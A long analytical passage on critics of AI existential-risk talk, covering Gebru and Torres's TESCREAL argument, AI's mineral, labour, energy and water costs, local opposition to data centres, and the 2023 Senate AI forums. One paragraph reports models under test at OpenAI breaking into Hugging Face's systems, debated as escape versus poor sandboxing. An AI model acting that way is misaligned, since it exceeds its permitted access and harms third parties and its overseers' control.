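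Gebru and her co-authors agree with the letter that decisions about AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", but they also object to leaving them to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. They want the people AI affects most to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what the models produce.

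Gebru and her co-authors object that the letter treats the development of ever larger models as inevitable and leaves the public to adapt. In their view, companies race to build these models because they expect to profit, and the public can decide more than "how fast to run". They do not say whether the six-month pause was a good idea.

### Whether the letter ignored present harms

Read literally, the reply's "addresses none" is wrong. The letter asks, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" It calls for watermarks, a proposal the reply quotes with approval and says the 2021 paper made first. The letter also mentions job losses and disruption to democracy, and it rejects rule by tech executives, which addresses at least part of the reply's complaint about concentrated power. Its demand for liability is close to the reply's demand that builders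 be accountable.

The charge is accurate about labour and data. The letter warns about AI taking people's jobs but does not mention the low-paid workers who help make it, or anyone's right to refuse the use of their writing or pictures. It doesn't mention discrimination either. Its objection to concentrated power is that executives are making decisions for everyone, not that their companies own so much of the industry, and it proposes that those companies help write the safety protocols.

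The letter also mostly presents propaganda and job losses as things society might choose to allow, whereas the reply is about injuries that people were already suffering. A fairer charge would be that the letter mentions some present harms briefly, as the early stages of something worse, and proposes few remedies designed for the people they affect. That is a serious criticism of the letter's priorities. Whether those priorities drew attention away from other causes is a separate question, which researchers have since tested with experiments.

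### How the letter's supporters answered

Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI seriously. He found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. This addresses the accusation about motive, at least for Musk, but not the complaint about emphasis, because a person can take two risks seriously and still write almost entirely about one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, defended the letter, saying it is sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

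The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the letter for reasons that had little to do with longtermism. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he published the day the letter appeared, he explained that his immediate worry was mediocre but widely used AI rather than superintelligence. He would have disagreed with Gebru and her co-authors much more about the letter than about the danger.

Two researchers cited in the letter raised objections that Tegmark did not address. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", a practical problem for a pause that was supposed to be verifiable. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her research that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She said AI could make those dangers worse long before it matched human intelligence. If she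 is right, anyone worried about extinction should pay a good deal of attention to today's faulty systems, and the two sides disagree less than either supposed.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the charge against longtermism in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, the last of which is longtermism. Transhumanists want to radically improve human beings with technology, and extropians were an optimistic, largely libertarian group of transhumanists in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to bring sudden and irreversible change. Cosmists, in the modern sense, hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalists here are members of an online community devoted to better reasoning, which took an early interest in AI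 risk. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have supplied the ideas, the people and much of the money behind the race to build AGI, and that the movements descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In the 2023 reply, Gebru and her co-authors had already complained that the letter listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as though it had not already done lasting harm. Gebru and Torres begin their historical evidence with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom links several of the later movements, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, written on the extropians' mailing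 list and helped to develop longtermism. In 1996 he sent that list an email containing racist claims about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. His 2002 catalogue of existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children.

The financial evidence is more recent. Peter Thiel, an early patron of the movement to build safe superintelligence, invested in DeepMind after its founders met him through a conference on the singularity. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has given heavily to work on existential risk, also backed DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. On this account, people who hope for utopia and people who fear apocalypse end up funding the same technology, because each group thinks the world will be safer if its own side builds it first. In a podcast interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran,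 2026), Gebru bluntly described the message as being that "if we, the good guys" control the machine god there will be a utopia, and otherwise an apocalypse.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say what passing a test would mean. They therefore recommend building systems for defined tasks. People who fear AGI could accept that recommendation without changing their minds about the danger.

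Critics object most often to the grouping. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), said an earlier version of the argument ignored a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology and grouped movements that contradict one another. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), made a similar complaint and accused Torres of presenting philosophers' thought experiments as if they were plans. None of these critics is a neutral outsider (Hughes runs a transhumanist institute), but they have a point. Many effective altruists give their money to malaria prevention, and some of the best-known rationalists want governments to ban the research that Thiel and Musk have funded. The label covers people on both sides of that dispute, so it can't explain why any of them took the side they did.

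The other weakness is inferring an idea's faults from its origins. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three were committed eugenicists. Researchers still use their methods, including to measure racial bias in AI. Gebru and Torres show convincingly that a small, closely connected group financed and staffed several of the leading laboratories, which matters a great deal to an argument about concentrated power. They have not shown that AI cannot escape human control, and Bostrom's email has no bearing on whether it can.

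### Gebru's position in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leading technology executives, including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Goodman (2026) interviewed Gebru in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru said the companies were marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws", which she called regulatory capture.

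Gebru already distrusted self-regulation in May 2023, when she said that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure (Fortune, 2023). But the reply to the pause letter did not mention regulatory capture, and it criticised a non-profit organisation that wanted binding rules and, if necessary, a government moratorium. By 2026 she was answering chief executives who had accepted a voluntary agreement, and the accusation has changed too. Critics in 2023 often feared that large firms would obtain rules too expensive for small ones to follow, whereas Gebru now says that the firms use frightening language to avoid rules altogether.

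Gebru gave her fullest account in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with 澎湃新闻, the Chinese news site known in English as The Paper. Much of it concerned OpenAI's security breach that summer, when models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Gebru thought it absurd to describe this as a powerful AI escaping. She said OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit software weaknesses, and the models did so. She thought the proper question was why the testers had failed to isolate them from the internet.

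Gebru is right about the isolation. But developers can train a model to exploit weaknesses without wanting it to attack another company, and people who warn about loss of control are concerned with this gap between what developers train a system to do and what they want from it. Bad security and unwanted behaviour can both contribute to the same accident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the supposedly rogue models, but Gebru does not accept this as a real audit. She says that effective altruists, including the Anthropic investor Tallinn, fund METR, and she wants experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' practices.

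Gebru also told The Paper that today's models are still stochastic parrots, because developers have added a great deal since GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism. Her example was a recent incident in which an AI system wrongly reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that AI had written the report. Like the Palestinian man's arrest, but with far more at stake, the incident strongly supports the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" about trusting fluent text. It also fits Dori-Hacohen's argument that unreliable AI could help start a war. But "parrot" is now a poor description of what models can do, even on Gebru's own account of the breach, because a model trained to find and exploit weaknesses in software is doing more than repeating phrases, whether or not it understands them.

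Gebru's explanation of the companies' motives has become harder to test. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking more about apocalypse as their stock-market flotations approached, and that they were now using this talk as an excuse not to go public. If the same talk can explain both a flotation and its delay, neither outcome is evidence for her theory. Gebru also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that AI could kill every human, but climate change would not. His answer suggests that he sincerely feared AI, and Gebru told The Paper that the creed inside these companies resembles a secular religion. People can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold, but accusing them of that is different from accusing them of inventing the beliefs to sell shares.

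Her list of neglected harms has grown since 2023. She now puts data centres' water use and environmental effects first, though the reply did not mention them, and she has added chatbots that children become addicted to. Emily Bender has not changed her position either. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked Senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat with Tegmark among the speakers. The argument that such warnings serve large companies fits Sanders poorly, since he has spent his career attacking those companies.

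Gebru's objection to the word "slow" has hardly changed. In October she said that people who talk about slowing AI down assume there is only one path and that the companies are merely moving along it too fast. She was encouraged that DeepSeek used older hardware, but its model was still huge and trained on huge amounts of data. She would rather see small organisations around the world build small models for particular tasks. She supports allowing enough time to test systems thoroughly, which was part of the pause letter's proposal. But when the companies building the largest models propose slowing down, she wants to know whether they mean taking time for such testing.

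## The minerals, labour, energy and data behind AI

Gebru's complaints about data centres and huge models are part of a broader account of AI as an extractivist industry, which takes minerals, energy, labour and data from people who gain little in return. Writers who hold this view worry more about what companies take to build AI than about what a very capable system might do, which is the main fear of people who warn of catastrophe. The harm these writers describe grows with the industry, whether or not its products become intelligent.

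### Crawford and Joler's map of a smart speaker

In 2018 Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute and Vladan Joler, a professor at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, published "Anatomy of an AI System", an essay and a very large diagram of what it takes to make, run and throw away one Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The essay opens with a woman asking an Echo to turn on the hall lights. Before it could do so, miners dug up lithium and tin, ships carried parts between continents and low-paid workers labelled data. Crawford and Joler argued that nobody can understand the toll by looking at minerals, labour or data alone. The woman has several roles in the system. She bought the speaker, but her commands also help train Amazon's software, and nobody pays her for them.

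Crawford (2021) expanded the map into a book, *Atlas of AI*. She visited Silver Peak, a Nevada town of about 125 people beside what was then the only working lithium mine in the United States, and wrote that the cloud is "made of rocks and lithium brine and crude oil". The Geneva Observer's *Atlas of AI* highlights her claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. She thinks it isn't artificial because it depends so heavily on fuel, natural resources and human labour. She introduces her doubts about its intelligence with Clever Hans, a horse that Berlin crowds believed could do arithmetic, and the people whose money and reputations depended on that belief.

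Lithium is a weaker example of AI's demand for minerals than it looks. By Crawford's own figures, Tesla used more than 28,000 tons of lithium hydroxide a year, about half the world's consumption, mostly for car batteries. Data centres need batteries for backup power, but manufacturers would still want nearly all of that lithium if everyone stopped building AI.

Crawford wants people to ask why they need AI in a given place at all, and she praises the cities that have banned facial recognition. HASTAC's *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review of her concluding chapter, complains that she calls for labour, climate and data campaigners to unite without explaining how, and that she dismisses the chance of putting AI to better uses. The review also quotes her objection that people who predict salvation from AI and people who predict doom share "a profoundly ahistorical view that locates power solely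 within the technology itself".

### Hao's comparison with colonial empires

Karen Hao, a journalist who trained as an engineer, wrote the most popular version of this account, her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. According to Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao interviewed about 260 people for the book, about 90 of them from OpenAI, but Sam Altman refused to speak to her. She had been developing the idea since 2019. She told Lounge that *Decolonial AI*, a paper from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was one of the two works that influenced her most.

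Karen Hao writes, in a passage on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, that European empires seized resources, exploited the labour of the people they subjugated and justified this by claiming to be superior and to need to compete with other empires. She sees the same features in AI companies. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern-Day Empires* (2025), she lists their use of data from people who never agreed to it, their badly paid contract workers and their control over research. The comparison has spread beyond technology journalism. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that Pope Leo XIV had warned of AI becoming a new form of colonialism.

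Hao's best historical parallel is the East India Company, which began as a trader, gained economic and then political power with the British Crown's support, and ended up ruling much of India. She thinks AI companies and the American government are now helping each other expand in a similar way. But the East India Company had an army, and Hao accepts that today's companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality", as the University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us* reports. This is a large concession, because violence stopped colonised people from refusing, while a government today can turn down a data centre. Hao gave the best answer to this objection in an interview with the AI Now Institute before the 2026 India summit. She argued that countries that colonialism left poor have little to offer except their minerals, data and people, so their freedom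 to refuse is worth less.

In the same interview, she said that companies present themselves as the good empire and that fear of AI going rogue "is why they need to have supreme control" of it. She also told the broadcaster Amy Goodman, according to a transcript from The Singju Post, that "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction, both conclude they must control it themselves. Gebru and Torres make much the same argument. Both versions have the same weakness, because many of the people most afraid of AGI want nobody to build it.

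### From the mine to the user

The figures Crawford and Joler collected show how unequally the supply chain divides its harms and rewards. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Amnesty International found people mining cobalt for about a dollar a day, including children as young as seven. People who live near the mines also bear the pollution long after traders have sold the metal. At rare-earth mines in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, 99.8% of what miners dig up is waste, which they dump in hills and streams. Refining one ton of rare earths produces about 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. Off the Indonesian island of Bangka, divers suck tin ore from the seabed through large tubes, and the tin becomes solder in electronics.

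Buyers can easily avoid knowing about this, because smelters mix metal from many sources. Intel had more than 19,000 suppliers and needed over four years to learn enough about them to keep Congolese tantalum out of its processors. These figures cover the whole electronics industry in the 2010s, however, and the tin in an AI chip is the same as the tin in a television. They show that AI shares responsibility for the damage, but not how large its share is.

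Companies make much more money further along the supply chain, where a handful of them design chips, manufacture them and rent out computing. The data centres that house the chips give builders well-paid work for a year or two, and the owner often gets a tax break, but a finished data centre employs few people. Paudel, writing for the Greenlining Institute, an American racial-justice group, says the gains "largely flow outward" while the burdens stay local. Neighbours live with noise and fumes from diesel generators.

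The companies also need text, pictures and recordings, most of which they have taken without asking. In an early case, DeepMind obtained the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free hospital trust in London in 2015. Later the companies collected books, journalism and art on a far larger scale. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for the piracy, or about $3,000 a book. Under the ruling, authors had no claim if Anthropic had bought their books second-hand and scanned them.

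Hao's favourite alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that built software to transcribe its archive of native speakers. It consulted its listeners throughout and refused to give their recordings to large technology companies. Its leaders say that colonists took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with data. The project shows that developers can ask for consent when they build one tool for one community, but not how to ask everyone who has ever written something on the internet. That may be a reason not to build models that need so much data.

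### The Kenyan workers who filtered text for OpenAI

The best-documented case of data work, the paid labelling, rating and filtering of material for AI systems, comes from Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four anonymous workers. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text, many describing child abuse, murder or torture, to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. About three dozen of Sama's Kenyan employees labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a filter, which it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

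Sama disputed much of this. Three workers said they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. (Hendrix mentioned in his interview with Hao that one worker, Mophat Okinyi, had a quota of 15,000 items a month. That is nearly 700 a shift, so it may have been his whole team's target.) Sama also said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. That is still less than a third of the $12.50 OpenAI paid, which Sama said also had to cover managers, benefits and premises.

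Quartz's *OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT* compared the wages with American minimum wages, which makes them look shocking but doesn't show how they compared with pay in Nairobi. It also seems to have the wrong number of workers, since in Perrigo's account 200 is the number of jobs lost when Sama gave up a separate contract with Facebook. Perrigo more usefully compares the labellers' pay with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. They earned roughly what they would have in an ordinary low-paid office job, for far worse work.

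All four workers told Perrigo that the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of bestiality he had read. The workers said counselling was rare and unhelpful, though Sama said therapists were available at any time. Okinyi told Hao that he lost his sense of who he was, and that his wife left him and took his stepdaughter. Another member of the team, Richard Mathenge, later described the work to TIME under his own name.

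Sama ended the contract eight months early. OpenAI had also asked it to collect violent and sexual images, and some of those it delivered fell into a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in that category. Most of the labellers moved to jobs without the $70 monthly bonus for handling explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". Refusing to buy such labour would therefore have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Higher pay, shorter shifts and proper treatment would have helped them more, and OpenAI could easily have afforded all three on a contract worth at most $200,000.

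The filter also addressed an immediate safety problem. It protected users from the abusive language that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned about, but the work harmed the people who had to read that language all day.

Four workers at one company can't show how common such treatment is, but later evidence has made it look less like an exception. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits Perrigo's earlier reporting on Sama's Facebook moderators with prompting a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union. In 2024 Gebru's institute, DAIR, helped launch the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers in several countries investigated their own workplaces. They could describe conditions that a visiting reporter would never see, though people who volunteer for such a project may have had worse experiences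 than their colleagues. Workers in rich countries have complained too. In January 2025 contractors in the United States sued Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to the big AI laboratories, claiming that disturbing material had injured them psychologically.

### Electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is less than 2% of all electricity use. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres' demand rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3%. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees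 $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but one large site can overwhelm a county's supply. Commons Library's *How to Stop a Data Centre*, a guide for campaigners, quotes an estimate that a large AI data centre can use a gigawatt, as much as 900,000 households. That comparison is sound, since a gigawatt running all year would give each household about 9,700 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than an average American home uses. About 55 such sites running at full power all year would use as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025. Each site needs local power lines and generating capacity, and residents may have to help pay for both.

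A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model took 0.24 watt-hours. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley 2026), the blogger Andy Masley compares prompts with microwaving a burrito. On Google's figure, running a 1,000-watt microwave for two minutes uses as much energy as about 140 prompts. Individuals have no reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But the figure describes one short answer, and a system that works alone on a programming task for hours uses far more. It also doesn't measure how the generators affect a family living next to them.

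### Water, and the error in Hao's book

Water figures are even more confusing, because withdrawing water is different from consuming it. A power station may withdraw water from a river for cooling and return most of it, while water that evaporates from a cooling tower is consumed. Hao's book originally said that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Hao (2025) corrected this, explaining that the researchers at the University of California, Riverside, who made the estimate meant withdrawal, including the water that power stations use. The total is about half of what Britain withdraws in a year.

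Willison (2025), in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's much less alarming estimate that all American data centres, most of which were not running AI, consumed between 200 million and 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of the national total. Both estimates could be right, since they measure different things in different places, but neither shows whether a desert town has enough water for a new data centre.

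Hao's more serious mistake was about one such town, Cerrillos, a district of Santiago with about 88,000 residents, where Google had proposed a data centre during a long drought. Hao wrote that the data centre could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population, and she repeated the claim in her interview with Hendrix. Masley, who also runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged the claim, and Hao acknowledged the error and thanked him, Undark (2025) reported. A Chilean government document had labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is a thousand litres.

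Dividing the document's total by the population would have exposed the mistake, because it gives each resident about 160 millilitres of water a day for all uses, less than a glass. With the right units, the figure is about 160 litres.

Hao's corrected claim is that the data centre could use more water than all the residents of Cerrillos. Google's application allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, and the residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, a ratio of 1.045. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, estimates the ratio at about 0.22, because data centres typically use around a fifth of what their permits allow. He adds that the data centre would then use 3% of the water in the municipal system the district relies on. Hao replied that researchers disagree about how far below the permitted maximum to estimate actual use, and that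 companies can ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit at three existing data centres by 48%.

Hao's new sentence is accurate, since she claims only what the data centre "could" use, but Masley is right that most readers will mistake a legal maximum for a forecast. Hao would have done better to give both numbers. Residents had good reason to object in either case, because even a fifth of the water used by 88,000 people is a lot for a single customer to want in a drought.

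The error doesn't make Hao's whole book unreliable, as some of her critics claimed. Her reporting on Okinyi, for example, doesn't depend on Chilean water statistics. But writers on extraction need to check their largest numbers more carefully. In 2018, Crawford and Joler made a similar mistake about gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated Victorian telegraph cables. They wrote that producing one ton took about 900,000 trees. At their own figure of 300 grams a tree, it would take about 3,300. The 900,000 figure is closer to the number of trees needed for the entire first transatlantic cable.

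### Opposition to data centres

At least 142 activist groups in 24 American states organised against data centres in the two years to September 2025, according to MediaJustice's *The People Say No* (2025). The AI Now Institute has worked closely with this movement. It published a draft guide to possible laws on 3 December 2025, and its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) followed in January. In April Alli Finn of AI Now presented the institute's case to campaigners in *The Data Center Storm* (Finn 2026), and in July Local Progress (2026) adapted the guide for local officials.

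The toolkit's stated aim is mainly to stop or slow construction. Its strongest local measures are bans and temporary moratoriums. Where those are politically impossible, it suggests zoning rules, limits on noise and water use, and conditional permits. Other measures would protect households from paying for the industry's power lines and stop developers from hiding important information. The toolkit also rates existing laws as weak, strong or very strong, so that councils can see what others have passed.

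The AI Now Institute calls data centres "tangible sites of corporate extractivism" and says there is little evidence that anyone needs so many. The charge of extraction fits many deals in which towns gave up tax revenue for a few permanent jobs. The claim about need is much weaker, since the 17% rise in data centres' electricity use in 2025 suggests that the new ones are being used. AI Now could admit this without weakening its case, because data centres can be in demand and still be bad for the towns that host them.

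On 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted across ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The votes came less than two months after the chief executives' warnings of catastrophe, which Lennard had called a convenient way to avoid these complaints.

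These results are limited evidence of opposition to AI, because measures reach the ballot mainly in places that already have organised opposition, and people can vote against a nearby data centre without opposing AI. A company that loses in one town can also try a town that has less money and fewer lawyers. This is why AI Now's toolkit includes state and federal measures as well as local ones, and it is a reason to doubt that local victories alone will reduce total extraction.

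### How far extraction bears on extinction

This evidence doesn't show whether AI could escape human control. Uranium mining gave many Navajo miners lung cancer, but their illness was no reason to doubt that the bombs governments built with uranium could destroy cities. Similarly, Okinyi's suffering is real whether or not a future model is dangerous, and it can't show how dangerous that model will be.

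If Crawford's claim that AI is not intelligent were true, it would count against the warnings of existential risk, and a reviewer at AI and Faith read *Atlas of AI* as rejecting the idea of an AI apocalypse. But her evidence about mines and workers doesn't show that AI is unintelligent. It shows what goes into a model, and people can learn what a model can do only by testing it. Crawford also doesn't think that unintelligent machines are harmless. In *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*, Ahmed (2026) opens with the history of gunpowder and the use of drone swarms, and introduces her as a woman warning of dangers ahead.

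AI's physical needs matter to some catastrophe scenarios. A system that needs power stations, replacement chips and thousands of suppliers can't easily do without people, so anyone who imagines it outliving humanity has to explain how it would keep its electricity supply. That dependence protects people only if they are willing to cut off the supplies. Hao's own account gives reason to doubt that they would, because she describes companies and governments that keep building for fear of losing to a rival.

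Extraction most weakens the argument that responsible people must build powerful AI quickly before someone worse does. Anyone who makes it is asking miners, data workers and towns with data centres to bear the harms of a safety plan they never agreed to, and should count those harms against the plan. People who want nobody to build such systems aren't asking for that sacrifice, and they can accept Hao's and Crawford's evidence and still fear extinction.

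## Objections to AI policy forums led by company executives

Residents can vote against a data centre but have much less say in how national governments and the United Nations respond to AI. Since 2023, officials have repeatedly consulted the heads of the largest AI companies, often in private, on how to make the technology safe. Critics say this lets the industry decide which dangers count. The companies did have far better access than anyone else at the best-known of these meetings, but it is harder to establish whether that access got them the policies they wanted.

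### The White House in 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The other participants were officials. Harris told the executives that they had a moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe. The administration met critics of the industry only after this meeting. In June Joe Biden met a group in San Francisco that included Joy Buolamwini, a researcher known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and in July Harris met leaders of unions, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations.

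On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined on 12 September, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems thoroughly before release and to tell users when AI had generated something. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told reporters that voluntary safeguards from closed-door talks were not enough. She wanted a much wider public debate because it would raise issues that threatened the companies' business models and that they would never volunteer to address. The text of the commitments supports her criticism, since it promised research on bias and privacy but nothing on market power, the pay of data workers or consent for the use of people's writing. The administration replied that the commitments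 were a first step and that binding measures would follow. Biden signed an executive order in October, which AI Now later praised.

### Schumer's opening forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" in June 2023 because he thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with the technology. More than 65 senators attended the first forum on 13 September, but they could not ask questions, and Schumer kept out the press and the public.

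Schumer's AI forum drew objections before it began. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, wanted him to invite more human-rights organisations led by black, brown, disabled and queer people. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to him to ask for a voice in a conversation that they said companies dominated. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, objected to the secrecy, calling closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. Inviting more campaigners would have satisfied the artists but not Warren, who wanted the public to hear what the executives said.

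Schumer replied that he had assembled "a balanced and diverse group". He told the guests in his opening remarks that Congress needed sceptics from the labour and civil-rights movements as well as people who build AI. The sceptics who came included the presidents of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild, along with Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Deborah Raji, who had complained that year about the "sci-fi narrative". Janet Murguía of UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights group, said she was going because officials too often consult such groups after the important choices have been made. Lazzaro (2023) wrongly wrote in *2023's most pleasant surprise* that only powerful technology executives were invited to the first session.

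Business had most of the seats. The official guest list that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later published has 31 names, 19 of them from companies or trade associations. Some guests had brought colleagues, but among the 22 principal guests listed in CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, 13 represented business, almost the same proportion.

### The other eight forums

The later sessions were more mixed. In this count of the official lists, "business" means companies, investors and trade associations.

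| Forum | Date in 2023 | Business | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening forum | 13 September | 19 | 12 |
| Innovation | 24 October | 8 | 13 |
| Workforce | 1 November | 4 | 11 |
| High-impact uses | 1 November | 8 | 8 |
| Elections and democracy | 8 November | 4 | 14 |
| Privacy and liability | 8 November | 3 | 13 |
| Transparency and copyright | 29 November | 10 | 9 |
| Safeguarding against risks | 6 December | 7 | 10 |
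| National security | 6 December | 10 | 11 |
| All nine | | 73 | 101 |

Business therefore had 61% of the seats at the opening forum and 38% at the rest. The line between business and "others" is debatable, because "others" includes a few consultants, the chairman of a law firm, and two people from a think tank founded and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Counting all of them as business would raise its total to 80 of 174, still less than half.

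Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller she was glad the later forums were more diverse but unhappy that the first, perhaps the most visible, had not been. Each later session drew far fewer senators and chief executives than the first.

Not all the guests from outside business were critics of it. At the national-security forum they included retired officers and defence analysts, and Miller counted only two civil-society groups and one union as counterweights. Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt. Most of the industry guests wanted the government to spend more on military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected that the government should not be "throwing billions of dollars out the window" on something so uncertain.

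Participants weren't guaranteed much time to speak, since the fourth forum gave sixteen people two hours. Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition to the police, got a good deal of that time. Dominique Harrison, an expert on racial equity, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but never got another turn. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, also attended, and answered "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked which other topics she would have liked to discuss.

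No one from AI Now or DAIR appears on the guest lists for Schumer's nine forums. Schumer heard from many people who worried about discrimination and jobs, but not from the two institutes that had done most to connect those harms to the industry's structure. He also devoted none of the forums to competition or market power. The choice of topics probably mattered more than the choice of guests, because someone who thinks a few firms own too much can't easily say so in a two-hour session on elections.

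The eighth forum, on 6 December, is the best evidence on whether executives used these meetings to spread fear of extinction. Schumer asked all seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe, and allowed each thirty seconds to answer. Stuart Russell told Miller that several people said zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Russell fears extinction himself, so he was not a neutral observer. But if his account is even roughly right, much of the industry played down the danger at the one forum devoted to it. Apart from the hosts, only two senators came, compared with eleven who attended at least part of the sessions on elections and privacy.

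The guests also discussed whether alarm about AI was a bid for regulatory capture. Attendees said the group quickly rejected the idea. This is weak evidence against it, since the group included senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies under suspicion.

Mike Capps, a software executive at the seventh forum, defended holding the forums behind closed doors. He told Lazzaro that without cameras, no senator was trying to get a partisan moment on television, and those who came wanted to learn. He may be right, but secrecy also makes it hard to find out who asked for what. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that the Senate was holding public hearings on AI over the same period, with witnesses ranging from Altman at the first to Mitchell at the sixth. Anyone can read their testimony. The working group published written statements from most of the guests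 at the eight later forums, but none from the opening one.

### Bletchley Park

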